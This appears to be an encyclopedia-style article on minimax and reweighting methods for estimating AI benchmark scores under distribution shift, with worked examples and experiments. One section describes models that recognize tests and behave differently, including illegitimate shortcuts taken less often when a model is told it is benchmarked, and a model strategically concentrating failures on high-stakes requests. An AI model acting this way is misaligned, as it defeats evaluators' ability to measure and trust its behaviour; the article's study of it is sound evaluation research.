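# Minimax regression under distribution shift and the estimation of AI evaluation scores

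## What an evaluation score estimates and what a minimax estimator promises

Minimax regression under distribution shift is a family of statistical methods for estimating an average, or fitting a prediction rule, when the data come from one population but the result is meant for another. In AI evaluation, the first population is the items of a benchmark (a set of test questions or tasks with a grading rule), and the second is the inputs a model receives once people use it. A minimax method uses the available estimator whose largest error, across all the cases the stated assumptions allow, is smallest. The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed a general theory of decisions from sample data between 1939 and 1950.

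A small example shows why the difference matters. A benchmark has 800 routine items and 200 hard ones. A model scores 0.90 on the routine items and 0.50 on the hard ones, so its benchmark score is

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.82.$$

A company then deploys the model in a setting where half the inputs are routine and half are hard. The model is as good at each kind as before, but its score there is $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.70$. The 0.82 was graded correctly, but it describes performance on the evaluation's mix of inputs, and the company needed to know the performance on its own mix.

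### The score as a sample average

Benchmark scores often appear without error bars. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats them as results of an experiment. Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population, so the average score on them estimates the average over the whole population.

Write P for the benchmark distribution, from which the items came, and Q for the deployment distribution, the distribution of inputs on which people will use the model. Let x stand for whatever the evaluator has recorded about an item, such as its topic or whether it is routine or hard. The score function m(x) is the model's expected score on an item with features x. If the items have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the benchmark score is their average $\bar s$, and it estimates

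$$\theta_P = \mathbb{E}_P[m(X)], \qquad \text{while the company wants} \qquad \theta_Q = \mathbb{E}_Q[m(X)].$$

In the example, taking the observed group scores as the true ones, $\theta_P$ is 0.82 and $\theta_Q$ is 0.70.

P is usually a convenient fiction, so it helps to ask what it stands for. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) documents a medical benchmark for which three physicians wrote the questions and four more reviewed them. For that benchmark, P is roughly the distribution of questions those three physicians would have produced if they had kept writing.

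For items graded right or wrong, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. With 1,000 items and a score of 0.82, the standard error is about 0.012, which gives a 95% interval from 0.796 to 0.844. Noise of this size already matters for rankings. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, reanalyses a public comparison of many models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant. But the deployment score of 0.70 is almost ten standard errors below 0.82, and sampling noise does not explain the difference. A benchmark of 100,000 items from the same P would narrow the interval to about 0.818 to 0.822 and leave the gap unchanged.

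The formula assumes that the items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). If every item has distribution P, the expected value of $\bar s$ is $\theta_P$, even if the items depend on one another. The width of the error bar depends on independence, which lets random errors on different items partly cancel.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. Items are exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, exchangeable items have identical distributions but can still depend on one another. In their example, two items score 0 or 1, with probability 1/8 for two failures, 1/8 for two successes and 3/8 for each of the mixed results. Each item succeeds half the time, so the average still aims at 0.5, but its variance is 1/16, half of what two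 independent items would give. Dependence can also push the other way. If every pair of items has correlation $\rho$ and each score has variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For the 1,000 items above, a correlation of only 0.01 between items raises the standard error from 0.012 to 0.040. A shared prompt template that happens to suit the model slightly well or slightly badly could produce such a correlation. A single run would not reveal it, because the template's effect is the same for every item.

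Dependence within groups of related questions is easier to spot and correct. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for dependence within passages, the standard error of a model's DROP score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

An evaluator can make any list of benchmark items exchangeable by shuffling it, so exchangeability within the benchmark is easy to guarantee but of little use. The useful assumption is that a deployment input is exchangeable with the benchmark items, which would give the next user input an expected score of $\theta_P$. This assumption fails in the example because a deployment input is hard with probability one half, compared with one fifth for a benchmark item.

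A benchmark score can estimate two different quantities, even when deployment is ignored. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark's own questions) from generalized accuracy (performance over the wider population of similar questions). The choice of questions adds no error to an estimate of benchmark accuracy, so the usual standard error is too large for it. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions but not over the population. Generalized accuracy corresponds to $\theta_P$, and neither quantity's error bar covers $\theta_Q$.

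### Training data, evaluation results and deployment inputs

Papers on distribution shift mostly compare "training data" with "test data". Those terms can be confusing in AI evaluation, which involves three datasets. The developer used the training data to build the model. The evaluation results are benchmark items with the model's grade on each. The deployment inputs come from users, usually without grades.

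*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that the i.i.d. assumption is irreparably broken for generative models, partly because a good test item should be deliberately unlike anything in the training data. That reason concerns how the benchmark relates to the training data, but an error bar for $\theta_P$ needs only independent draws from P, however much P differs from the training data. The paper also points out that a model's earlier answers in a multi-turn conversation feed into its later ones, which does affect the error bar if the evaluator grades each turn as a separate item.

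The training data matter to a score estimate mainly when benchmark items leak into them. A model can then do better on the leaked items than on fresh items of the same kind, which makes $\bar s$ overstate the performance a user will get. To prevent this, the evaluation program that NIST announced in July 2026 hides its test sets from developers, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports.

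The word "training" can also cause confusion here. An evaluator can predict scores on new inputs by fitting a regression of score on features, with the evaluation results as the regression's training data. A theorem about shift between training and test distributions then applies to the shift from evaluation data to deployment inputs, and the AI model's own training set is not involved.

### What can change between benchmark and deployment

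Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between P and Q but m(x) stays the same, while under conditional shift m(x) changes. The example with scores of 0.82 and 0.70 is pure covariate shift, because the share of hard inputs rises from 20% to 50% while the model still scores 0.50 on hard inputs and 0.90 on the rest.

The density ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ measures how much more common an input is under Q than under P. It is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for routine inputs and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for hard ones. Under covariate shift it links the two populations:

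$$\theta_Q = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,m(X)] = 0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.50 = 0.70.$$

The link also needs overlap, the condition that every kind of input found in deployment can occur in the benchmark. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, make the stronger assumption that the density ratio never exceeds some finite constant. Without overlap, the ratio is infinite for some inputs, and the benchmark contains no evidence about them. If the benchmark had no hard items, the evaluator would see a score of 0.90, but the deployment score could be anything from 0.45 (the model fails every hard input) to 0.95 (it solves them all). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) stress in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that an analyst can compare a model's performance at a given x across two distributions only where both contain that x.

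Evaluation prompts may not overlap with the queries a model receives in deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from ordinary chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the ordinary queries. Low similarity does not prove zero overlap, and according to the paper, such a benchmark could still resemble real attack traffic. Whether the gap is alarming therefore depends on the deployment population of interest.

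Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift also depends on what the evaluator recorded. Suppose x records only an item's topic, and the share of hard inputs rises equally within every topic. Then the expected score at each x is lower in deployment than on the benchmark, which looks like conditional shift even though the model's behaviour on each input has not changed. If x also records difficulty, the same change is covariate shift. Cai and colleagues recommend looking for such extra features when the relation between inputs and outcomes seems to have moved. Ulichney and Coston note that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption directly without outcomes from the target population, and deployment inputs usually come without outcomes.

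The medical benchmark mentioned above shows that much of a real gap can fall outside covariate shift. Models identified the right condition in 95% of its cases, but when members of the public used the models as assistants in a randomized trial, the figure was 34%. Raman and colleagues break the drop into steps. Replacing the doctors' queries with patients' own single messages lowered performance to 83%, and allowing several turns of conversation lowered it to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what happens after the model answers, when a person rather than the model makes the decision. The sizes of the first two steps depend on their order, and they offer the split as a rough diagnosis. In this order, correcting for the mix of queries could recover at most 12 of the 61 missing points. Most of the rest came from changes in the task and in what the trial measured, which reweighting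 single-message items cannot reproduce.

### Risk, minimax risk and regret

Wald's theory starts from a list, S, of possible states of the world. For prediction across populations, Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, define a state as a pair of populations, the one that generates the data and the one of interest. This definition suits evaluation scores well because each state then fixes both P and Q. All the assumptions are expressed by which states S includes.

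An estimator T is a rule that turns evaluation results into a number. Its risk in state s is its mean loss across all the samples that could have turned up in that state, a definition that *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) traces to Wald. With squared error as the loss,

$$R(T,s) = \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[(T - \theta_Q(s))^2\bigr].$$

The worst-case risk of T is $\sup_{s \in S} R(T,s)$, its largest risk over the states. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator achieves,

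$$\inf_T \, \sup_{s \in S} R(T,s),$$

and an estimator that attains it is a minimax estimator.

In a two-state version of the running example, deployment in state A has the same mix as the benchmark, so the right answer is 0.82. In state B half the inputs are hard, and the right answer is 0.70. The evaluator cannot tell which state holds, because the benchmark results look the same in both. The estimators compared here take a weighted average of the two group scores, with weights that add up to one. The table gives their root-mean-square errors (the square root of the risk) for a benchmark that always contains 800 routine and 200 hard items.

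| Weight on routine / hard | Typical report | Error in state A | Error in state B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20 (the benchmark score) | 0.82 | 0.011 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.121 | 0.018 | 0.121 |
| 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |

The last row is the minimax choice among these estimators. Moving the weights in either direction makes one of the two errors larger. The reported 0.76 differs from the true deployment score by about 0.06 in both states. The guarantee that the typical error will not exceed 0.062 applies only if the world is in state A or state B. If all the inputs turn out to be hard, the true score is 0.50 and the estimate is off by 0.26, but the guarantee does not cover that case.

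The minimax estimate, 0.76 here, also differs from the worst-case score, which is 0.70. The worst-case score is the lowest expected score over an uncertainty set, the collection of deployment distributions that a guarantee is meant to cover. Someone deciding whether the model clears a safety threshold may well want the worst-case score, while the minimax estimate suits someone who needs a number that is never far off in either direction.

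Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, thought the minimax criterion too conservative and proposed judging a choice by its regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best choice for the state that actually holds. For a predictor f from a class F, with expected loss $R_Q(f)$ on distribution Q, the regret is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_Q(f) = R_Q(f) - \inf_{f' \in F} R_Q(f').$$

In the two-state example this hardly matters. Some weighting does very well in each state, so there is little to subtract, and the minimax-regret weights are again almost exactly 0.65 and 0.35. The two criteria give different answers when one distribution is noisier than another. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which one distribution always produces 0.1, the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only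 allowed predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. The expected squared losses on the two distributions are 0.04 and 0.29 for predicting 0.3, and 0.25 and 0.26 for predicting 0.6. Minimax risk therefore picks 0.6, because its worst loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. But 0.25 of the loss on the second distribution is noise that no prediction can remove. Measured against the better of the two predictions on each distribution, the largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6. Minimax regret therefore picks 0.3, which is also nearer on the whole to the two true means, 0.1 and 0.5.

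### A robust estimate is not a robust model

Much of the work on distribution shift aims to build a better model. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), for instance, chooses the predictor that minimizes the largest expected loss over an uncertainty set of distributions. Agarwal and Zhang propose regret as the training objective instead. Both methods produce a new predictor with new behaviour.

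Estimating a model's score does not change the model. In Ulichney and Coston's setup, the predictor is an arbitrary black box, the loss function is given, and the unknown is the predictor's average loss in the target population. In the running example, a developer who makes the model more robust might raise its score on hard items from 0.50 to 0.60, which would lift the deployment score from 0.70 to 0.75. An evaluator who makes the *estimate* more robust leaves the deployment score at 0.70 and only reduces how far the reported score can be from it.

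A model's robustness does not determine the accuracy of its score estimate. A brittle model can have an accurate estimate, with a low score and a tight error bar, and a model trained for robustness can have a badly wrong one if its benchmark contains few of the inputs that users send. The methods still overlap, because an analyst can use DRO or a regret objective to train the regression that predicts scores. This training does not change the AI model being scored.

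### What the adversary controls

Statisticians often describe the worst case as a game in which an imaginary adversary, who knows the estimator, picks the least favourable state that the assumptions permit. Minimax analyses of evaluation scores differ in what they let this adversary vary.

The adversary can choose the deployment distribution. Agarwal and Zhang use this setup, with test distributions that reweight the original data. In the running example, the scores stay fixed at 0.50 on hard inputs and 0.90 on the rest, and the adversary chooses the share of hard inputs. The lowest possible score is 0.70 if the evaluator caps that share at 50%, and 0.50 if there is no cap.

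The adversary can also choose the score function, m(x). Here the evaluator knows the deployment inputs but not how well the model does on all of them, and assumes only that m(x) cannot change too abruptly between similar inputs. Dominitz and Manski list smoothness and bounded variation among the restrictions that let data at one value of x carry information about another. Suppose that deployment includes some very hard inputs, one step beyond anything in the benchmark, and that the score can change by at most 0.40 per step of difficulty. The adversary can then set the score on those inputs anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90. This range depends on the assumed limit of 0.40, which the benchmark results do not establish, because they show a change of 0.40 between routine and hard inputs but include no data on the next step.

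In *Worst-Case Analysis for Randomly Collected Data* (Chen, Valiant and Valiant, 2019), the adversary instead chooses the item values themselves, within fixed bounds. The paper does not assume that grades come from a distribution. Each item in a finite list has a fixed value, and the only randomness is in which items end up in the sample and which in the target. The evaluator knows this selection process, and the estimator is judged by its expected error over the random selection.

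Suppose the adversary decides in advance whether the model answered each of 10,000 logged, ungraded deployment inputs correctly, and the evaluator then grades 1,000 of them chosen by simple random sampling. The sample average still has a standard error of at most 0.015, because the adversary had to choose the outcomes before the evaluator drew the sample. If the selection process can never select some of the inputs, the adversary can put the failures among those inputs.

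## Naming the deployment population and finding out what changed

Estimating a deployment score requires first specifying whose requests count, which tasks they involve, what tools the model can use and what period the score covers. For the company in the running example, the target might be all requests that its customers submit in English through the claims form between January and March 2027, answered by the current version of the model with document search switched on. Changing any part of that description can change the score. Without document search, the model may fail requests it now gets right, which changes m(x), and adding a second language brings in requests that the benchmark may not contain.

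*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that regulators should require explicit boundaries of this kind, along with evidence that connects the tests to them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from the safety records of self-driving cars. It treats the deployment distribution as part of the claim, so extending a score to other users or conditions requires further evidence.

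The description should also state the unit being counted. Lin and colleagues point out that a count of crashes does not measure risk without the number of miles driven, and that the choice of denominator determines what the rate measures. Choosing between requests and customers has the same effect. Suppose 80% of the company's customers send only routine requests, while the other 20% send only hard ones but send four times as many each. Half of all requests are then hard, and the average score per request is 0.70. The average per customer is $0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.82$. This equals the benchmark score, which would therefore have been correct as an average over customers, although the company was wrong to rely on it as an average over requests.

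### Open-ended use and bounded workflows

A verbal description of the deployment population does not establish that future requests will resemble any data the evaluator holds. Mukundan and colleagues argue that, for open-ended conversations with language models, defining a probability distribution over all possible inputs does not show that future interactions will follow it. Past conversations do not show this either, because what a user types next may depend on the model's last answer, the interface and the user's own choices. If an evaluator cannot justify the assumptions that link the evaluation data to future use, they argue, nobody can defend reading the benchmark average as a guarantee for that use.

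The deployment population Q depends partly on the model's own answers. Suppose customers start with 100 routine and 100 hard requests, and resend once any request that the model fails. A model that scores 0.90 on routine requests and 0.50 on hard ones causes 10 routine resends and 50 hard ones, so hard requests make up 150 of 260, or about 58%. A new model with the same routine score but 0.70 on hard requests would cause 30 hard resends, and hard requests would be about 54% of its traffic. Because each model has its own Q, an evaluator who scores the new model on the old model's logs is estimating something slightly different from what the new model's users will get.

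A bounded workflow avoids much of this. If the model reads one claims form, fills in one field and stops, its output has little influence on the next form, and last year's forms are a reasonable guide to this year's. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a distributional model may be defensible for such a workflow. Elsewhere they recommend scenario tests and analysis over plausible environments, which support narrower claims.

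The best reply is that an evaluator can sample from a distribution without being able to write it down. Nobody has a formula for what a car will meet on public roads, which are about as open-ended as conversation. Yet Kusano and colleagues, whose work Lin and colleagues describe, compared the crash record of Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks built from human driving. Those miles were the sample, and the comparison applies to places and conditions like those in which the cars drove. Likewise, an evaluator who grades a random sample of last month's requests gets a valid estimate for last month without a theory of how users behave. The evaluator must still extrapolate to next month, as in any forecast, and minimax methods allow for this by replacing the single Q with a set of distributions.

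This reply works for past use, but it answers less of the objection for future use, because someone still has to justify the size of the set, and a new model or a redesigned interface can move users outside it. Rare events also require very large samples. According to Lin and colleagues, demonstrating a difference in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The two positions are still similar in method, since an analysis over plausible environments is close to what a worst-case score provides.

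### Comparing inputs and checking overlap

After choosing a target population, the evaluator can look for how it differs from the benchmark. It makes sense to start with the logged inputs, which are the cheapest evidence because they need no grades. The evaluator first compares the two sets of inputs, then checks for overlap by looking for kinds of input that the benchmark lacks, and only then pays people to grade a few deployment answers. The overlap check also has to come before the grading because, as Cai and colleagues stress, scores at a given x are comparable only where both the benchmark and the deployment population contain that x.

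An evaluator can sometimes compare inputs just by counting. In the running example, 20% of benchmark items are hard, while about 50 of 100 logged requests would be, a difference of six standard errors. When there are many features, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell benchmark items from deployment inputs. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the evaluator has found no change of mix in the recorded features. In the example, with equal numbers from each side, the best rule labels every hard input "deployment" and every routine one "benchmark", and is right 65% of the time.

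Neither outcome shows how the score will change. A classifier may succeed by detecting the benchmark's formatting, which might not affect the model's accuracy, or fail because x leaves out whatever changed. Mukundan and colleagues warn that neither a dataset's size nor its demographic balance is enough to establish that it is representative. They cite Zech and colleagues (2018), who found that the performance of pneumonia detection models varied between hospitals. There was evidence that the models could exploit hospital-specific information, which a table of patients' ages and sexes would not have revealed.

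Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that, without overlap, even the size of a conditional shift has no definite value. The usual measure averages the gap between the old m(x) and the new one, and the old m(x) is arbitrary on inputs that the benchmark distribution cannot produce.

For scores between 0 and 1, the arbitrariness has limits. Suppose 10% of deployment requests are of a kind absent from the benchmark (say, requests that come with a photograph), and the rest are half routine and half hard. Write u for the model's unknown score on the new kind. If m(x) holds for the others,

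$$\theta_Q = 0.45 \times 0.90 + 0.45 \times 0.50 + 0.10\,u = 0.63 + 0.10\,u.$$

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the data are consistent with any deployment score from 0.63 to 0.73. A benchmark ten times as large would reduce the sampling error of about 0.017 at each end, but it would not narrow the interval, because the width equals the share of the new kind. Someone who must report a single number can choose the midpoint, 0.68. Sampling error aside, its worst-case error is 0.05, the smallest of any choice.

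An evaluator might drop the photograph requests and reweight the rest, which gives 0.70. This is equivalent to assuming that u is also 0.70. Dropping them is legitimate if the evaluator also limits the claim to the other 90% of requests.

Whether the interval is good enough depends on the decision. When the evidence supports only a range of values, Mukundan and colleagues ask whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. A company that requires a score of 0.55 can go ahead without learning anything about u, but one that requires 0.70 has to estimate it. Grading just 50 photograph requests would estimate u with a standard error of at most 0.071. Because these requests make up a tenth of deployment, that contributes at most 0.007 to the error of the overall score.

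How often such gaps appear depends partly on which features the evaluator chooses. Recording more features of each input makes m(x) more likely to hold, but it also divides the data into smaller cells, and more of them will contain no benchmark data.

Chen and Xia deal with missing overlap by pairing each deployment input with nearby benchmark inputs and comparing outcomes across the pairs. They form the pairs by optimal transport, a method that matches two distributions at the least total distance. Their measure of conditional shift is always defined, and an analyst can estimate it from graded benchmark and deployment samples. However, it can be nonzero even when m(x) is unchanged. In the original example, a rise from 20% to 50% hard inputs forces 30% of the benchmark, all of it routine, into pairs with hard deployment inputs. Scores differ by 0.40 within those pairs, so the measure is $0.3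 \times 0.40 = 0.12$ (leaving out a smoothing term), even though the model behaves identically on each kind of input. An evaluator still has to compare grades at the same x to find out whether m(x) changed.

### Testing whether m(x) held

Now suppose there are no photograph requests, and deployment is again half routine and half hard, but the model's accuracy on hard requests has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30. Perhaps the hard requests in deployment depend on policy documents that changed after the benchmark's authors wrote their questions. The true score is

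$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.60.$$

Reweighting the benchmark to the deployment mix still gives 0.70. The benchmark results and the deployment inputs are the same as if accuracy had stayed at 0.50, so an evaluator cannot detect the fall by reweighting inputs. Weights of 25% routine and 75% hard would happen to give 0.60, but nothing in the inputs would lead the evaluator to choose them.

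A few fresh grades can separate the two cases if the evaluator concentrates them on hard requests. With 100 graded hard requests from deployment, the expected drop of 0.20 is about three and a half standard errors. If the same 100 grades were spread at random over all requests, they would average about 0.60 against a predicted 0.70. That gap is only 1.9 standard errors, and a conventional significance test would miss it about half the time. Even with 100 grades on hard requests, a fall from 0.50 to 0.45 is less than one standard error, so a model that passes this check may still have changed by several points.

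The graded requests also have to be a random sample within each kind, and the requests that users choose to rate rarely are. If users rate failures twice as often as successes, a model with a true score of 0.70 will score 0.54 on the rated answers. Lin and colleagues describe a comparable problem in the crash reports that US regulators collect from makers of automated vehicles. Companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same crash.

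### An experiment with both kinds of shift

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, simulated both problems on CLINC, a public dataset for sorting user requests by intent. Some of its requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the intents the classifier knows. The paper studies a gate that answers when a confidence score is high enough and abstains otherwise. The gate's precision is the share of its answers that are right, and its coverage is the share of requests it answers. The method uses graded calibration examples to look for a confidence threshold at which it can certify a precision of at least 0.90. The certificate applies only to requests from the same distribution as those examples. CLINC's official test set doesn't meet that condition, since 18.18% of its requests are out of scope, compared with 6.25% in the pool that Priye and colleagues used for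 evaluation.

The controlled experiment used five trained models, with 30 repetitions for each, and eleven scenarios fixed in advance. Some scenarios changed only the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a change in label frequencies. Others kept the requests the same and turned a fraction of the model's confident correct answers into errors, which simulates a conditional shift. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the old gate's precision fell to 0.753. The table gives the results of the repairs.

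| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true label frequencies | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 0.867 | 0.687 |
| Conditional shift, 5% severity | Recalibrating on fresh deployment labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Conditional shift, 10% severity | Recalibrating on fresh deployment labels | no certificate | 0 |

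Reweighting corrected for the change in label frequencies, but the gate then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated ratios, it answered more of them but missed the 0.90 precision target. Reweighting had no effect under the conditional shift, because the inputs had not changed and every density ratio was therefore one. At 5% severity, fresh labels restored the precision but roughly halved coverage. At 10% severity, no repetition produced a certificate, presumably because the added errors alone reached the 10% that the target allows.

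Priye and colleagues also tried a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and watched for changes. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time. An evaluator needs more labels when performance is close to the target. They calculate that an 80% chance of certifying each of 50 groups of requests at 0.90 requires 450 labelled examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

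The conditional shift here is artificial and affects the confident answers that the gate relies on, so a real change in a model's behaviour may not cause the same losses of coverage. A real conditional shift would still leave no signal in the inputs, which follows from the definition of the density ratio. When the goal is to estimate an average score, these repairs widen the error bar instead of closing a gate.

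### Models that recognize a test

A model can cause a conditional shift if it recognizes that a request is part of a test and acts differently than it would for a user. The fall from 0.50 to 0.30 could arise because the model takes more care over hard items when it thinks they are part of a test. Adding the model's suspicion that it is being tested to the features in x would not fix the estimate, and could turn the conditional shift into a lack of overlap, since the benchmark may contain few items that the model believes are real use.

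Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's safety findings on the model, suggests that the problem occurs in practice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card's finding that in 43% of transcripts from the behavioural audit, the model's awareness of being tested influenced a choice it made. For three earlier Claude models the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema finds the card's wording unclear, and objects that it gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Taken at face value, the 43% figure supports only a loose bound. If awareness made no difference in the other 57% of transcripts, removing it could move a pass-or-fail average over the audit by up to 0.43 in either direction.

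*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 took illegitimate shortcuts much less often when told that it was in a benchmark. Being told this hardly changed its predecessor's behavior. If that pattern holds more widely, scores on recognizable tests will overstate how well a model behaves with users.

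A new set of test questions may be just as recognizable to the model as the old one. It is safer to get fresh labels by grading a random sample of the answers the model has already given to real requests, because it can no longer adjust them.

Risk can be concentrated even when the estimated average is accurate. The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute notes that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, with the remaining failures treated as scattered at random according to the data distribution. The team considers the worst case for safety to be a sufficiently advanced model that could strategically control where those failures occur. Such a model would take the role of the imaginary adversary in a minimax analysis.

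Suppose a model handles 100,000 requests and fails one in a thousand, and 100 of the requests authorize large payments. If the 100 failures fall at random, the expected number among the payment requests is 0.1. A model that failed selectively could fail on all 100 payment requests and still average 0.999. A random sample of 1,000 graded requests would contain none of the payment requests about 37% of the time. An evaluator who cares about the payment requests has to name them as a separate deployment population and grade them directly.

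## Correcting for a known change in inputs

The easiest shift to correct is the covariate shift in the original running example, where the benchmark contains both kinds of input and the company has logs of its customers' requests. An evaluator can then estimate the deployment score from the graded benchmark items and a sample of deployment inputs, without grading any deployment answers.

### Weighting the benchmark items

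One way is to multiply each benchmark score by the density ratio and take the average,

$$\hat\theta_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,s_i .$$

Statisticians call this importance weighting. It works because the benchmark density cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,m(X)] = \int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,m(x)\,dx = \int q(x)\,m(x)\,dx = \theta_Q .$$

The cancellation relies on overlap between the two input distributions. In the example, the model solves 720 routine items, each with weight 0.625, and 100 hard items, each with weight 2.5. The weighted total is 450 + 250 = 700, or 0.70 when divided by 1,000.

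Unequal weights cost precision. A common measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640 .$$

The 1,000 weighted items give an estimate about as precise as 640 items drawn from deployment would. Its standard error is 0.018, compared with 0.014 for 1,000 graded deployment items.

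Now suppose the benchmark has 990 routine items and only 10 hard ones. The weights become 0.505 for routine items and 50 for hard ones, and the effective sample size falls to 40. The estimate is still 0.70 on average, but its standard error is 0.079, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.86. One more correct answer among the ten hard items would raise the estimate by 0.05. To get back to a standard error of 0.018, the evaluator could enlarge the benchmark to about 20,000 items with the same mix, or just write 190 more hard items.

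Analysts often cap large weights to make the estimate less variable. With weights capped at 10 and rescaled to average one, the effective sample size rises from 40 to 287 and the standard error falls to 0.028, but the estimate is now centred on 0.83. The effective sample size depends only on how uneven the weights are, so capping them raises it even though the evaluator still has only ten hard items.

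Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran into this problem when they reweighted logged answers from one model configuration to estimate how other configurations would score on 4,961 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but the estimates still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, about the same as chance. The logged configuration had rarely produced the kind of answer that the others typically give.

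They derive a floor on the standard error that explains the failure. Take a region that holds a share α of the target distribution and a share β of the logged data, and let σ be the smallest standard deviation of the outcomes there. The standard error of an importance-weighted estimate is then at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}} .$$

For the hard items in the 1% benchmark, this is $0.5 \times 0.5/\sqrt{0.01 \times 1{,}000} = 0.079$, which accounts for nearly all of the standard error. Landesberg and Narayan weighted whole answers, where overlap is much poorer than it usually is for inputs, so their result is more relevant to reusing old answers than to reweighting a benchmark.

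An evaluator usually has to estimate the density ratio, and can do so with the same classifier that helps to detect a change in inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of evaluation and deployment inputs, and g(x) is its probability that an input comes from deployment, then $w(x) = g(x)/(1-g(x))$. For a hard input in the original example, g(x) is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so w(x) is 2.5. Estimating the ratio is simple with two kinds of input, but much harder when x is the text of a request.

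### Predicting the scores instead

The evaluator can avoid weights altogether by fitting a regression $\hat m(x)$ to the benchmark results and averaging its predictions over N deployment inputs,

$$\hat\theta_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat m(x_j) .$$

With only two kinds of input, the natural regression predicts each group's average, 0.90 or 0.50. Deployment inputs are split evenly between the two kinds, so the regression estimate is again 0.70, the same as the weighted one. The two estimates differ when x has many features and the evaluator has to assume a shape for m(x), for instance that the score falls linearly with request length. The regression can then use common benchmark inputs to make stable predictions for rare ones, but those predictions will be wrong if the assumed shape is wrong.

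Good accuracy on held-out benchmark items is only weak evidence that a regression will estimate the deployment score well. On the benchmark with 1% hard items, a regression that predicts 0.90 for everything has a root-mean-square error of only 0.04 relative to m(x). On the deployment inputs, the error is 0.28, and the estimated score is 0.90 when the correct score is 0.70.

### Combining weights and a regression

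The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression estimate and uses the weights to correct it. The correction is the weighted average of the regression's residuals on the benchmark:

$$\hat\theta_{dr} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat m(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(x_i)\,\bigl(s_i - \hat m(x_i)\bigr) .$$

Statisticians also call it augmented inverse propensity weighting, a name from the 1990s work on missing data in which the method originated. The table applies it to the original benchmark, with some deliberate mistakes. Weights of 0.75 and 2.0 would be correct if 40% of deployment inputs were hard.

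| Regression (routine / hard) | Weights (routine / hard) | Regression estimate | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.50 (right) | 1 / 1 (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
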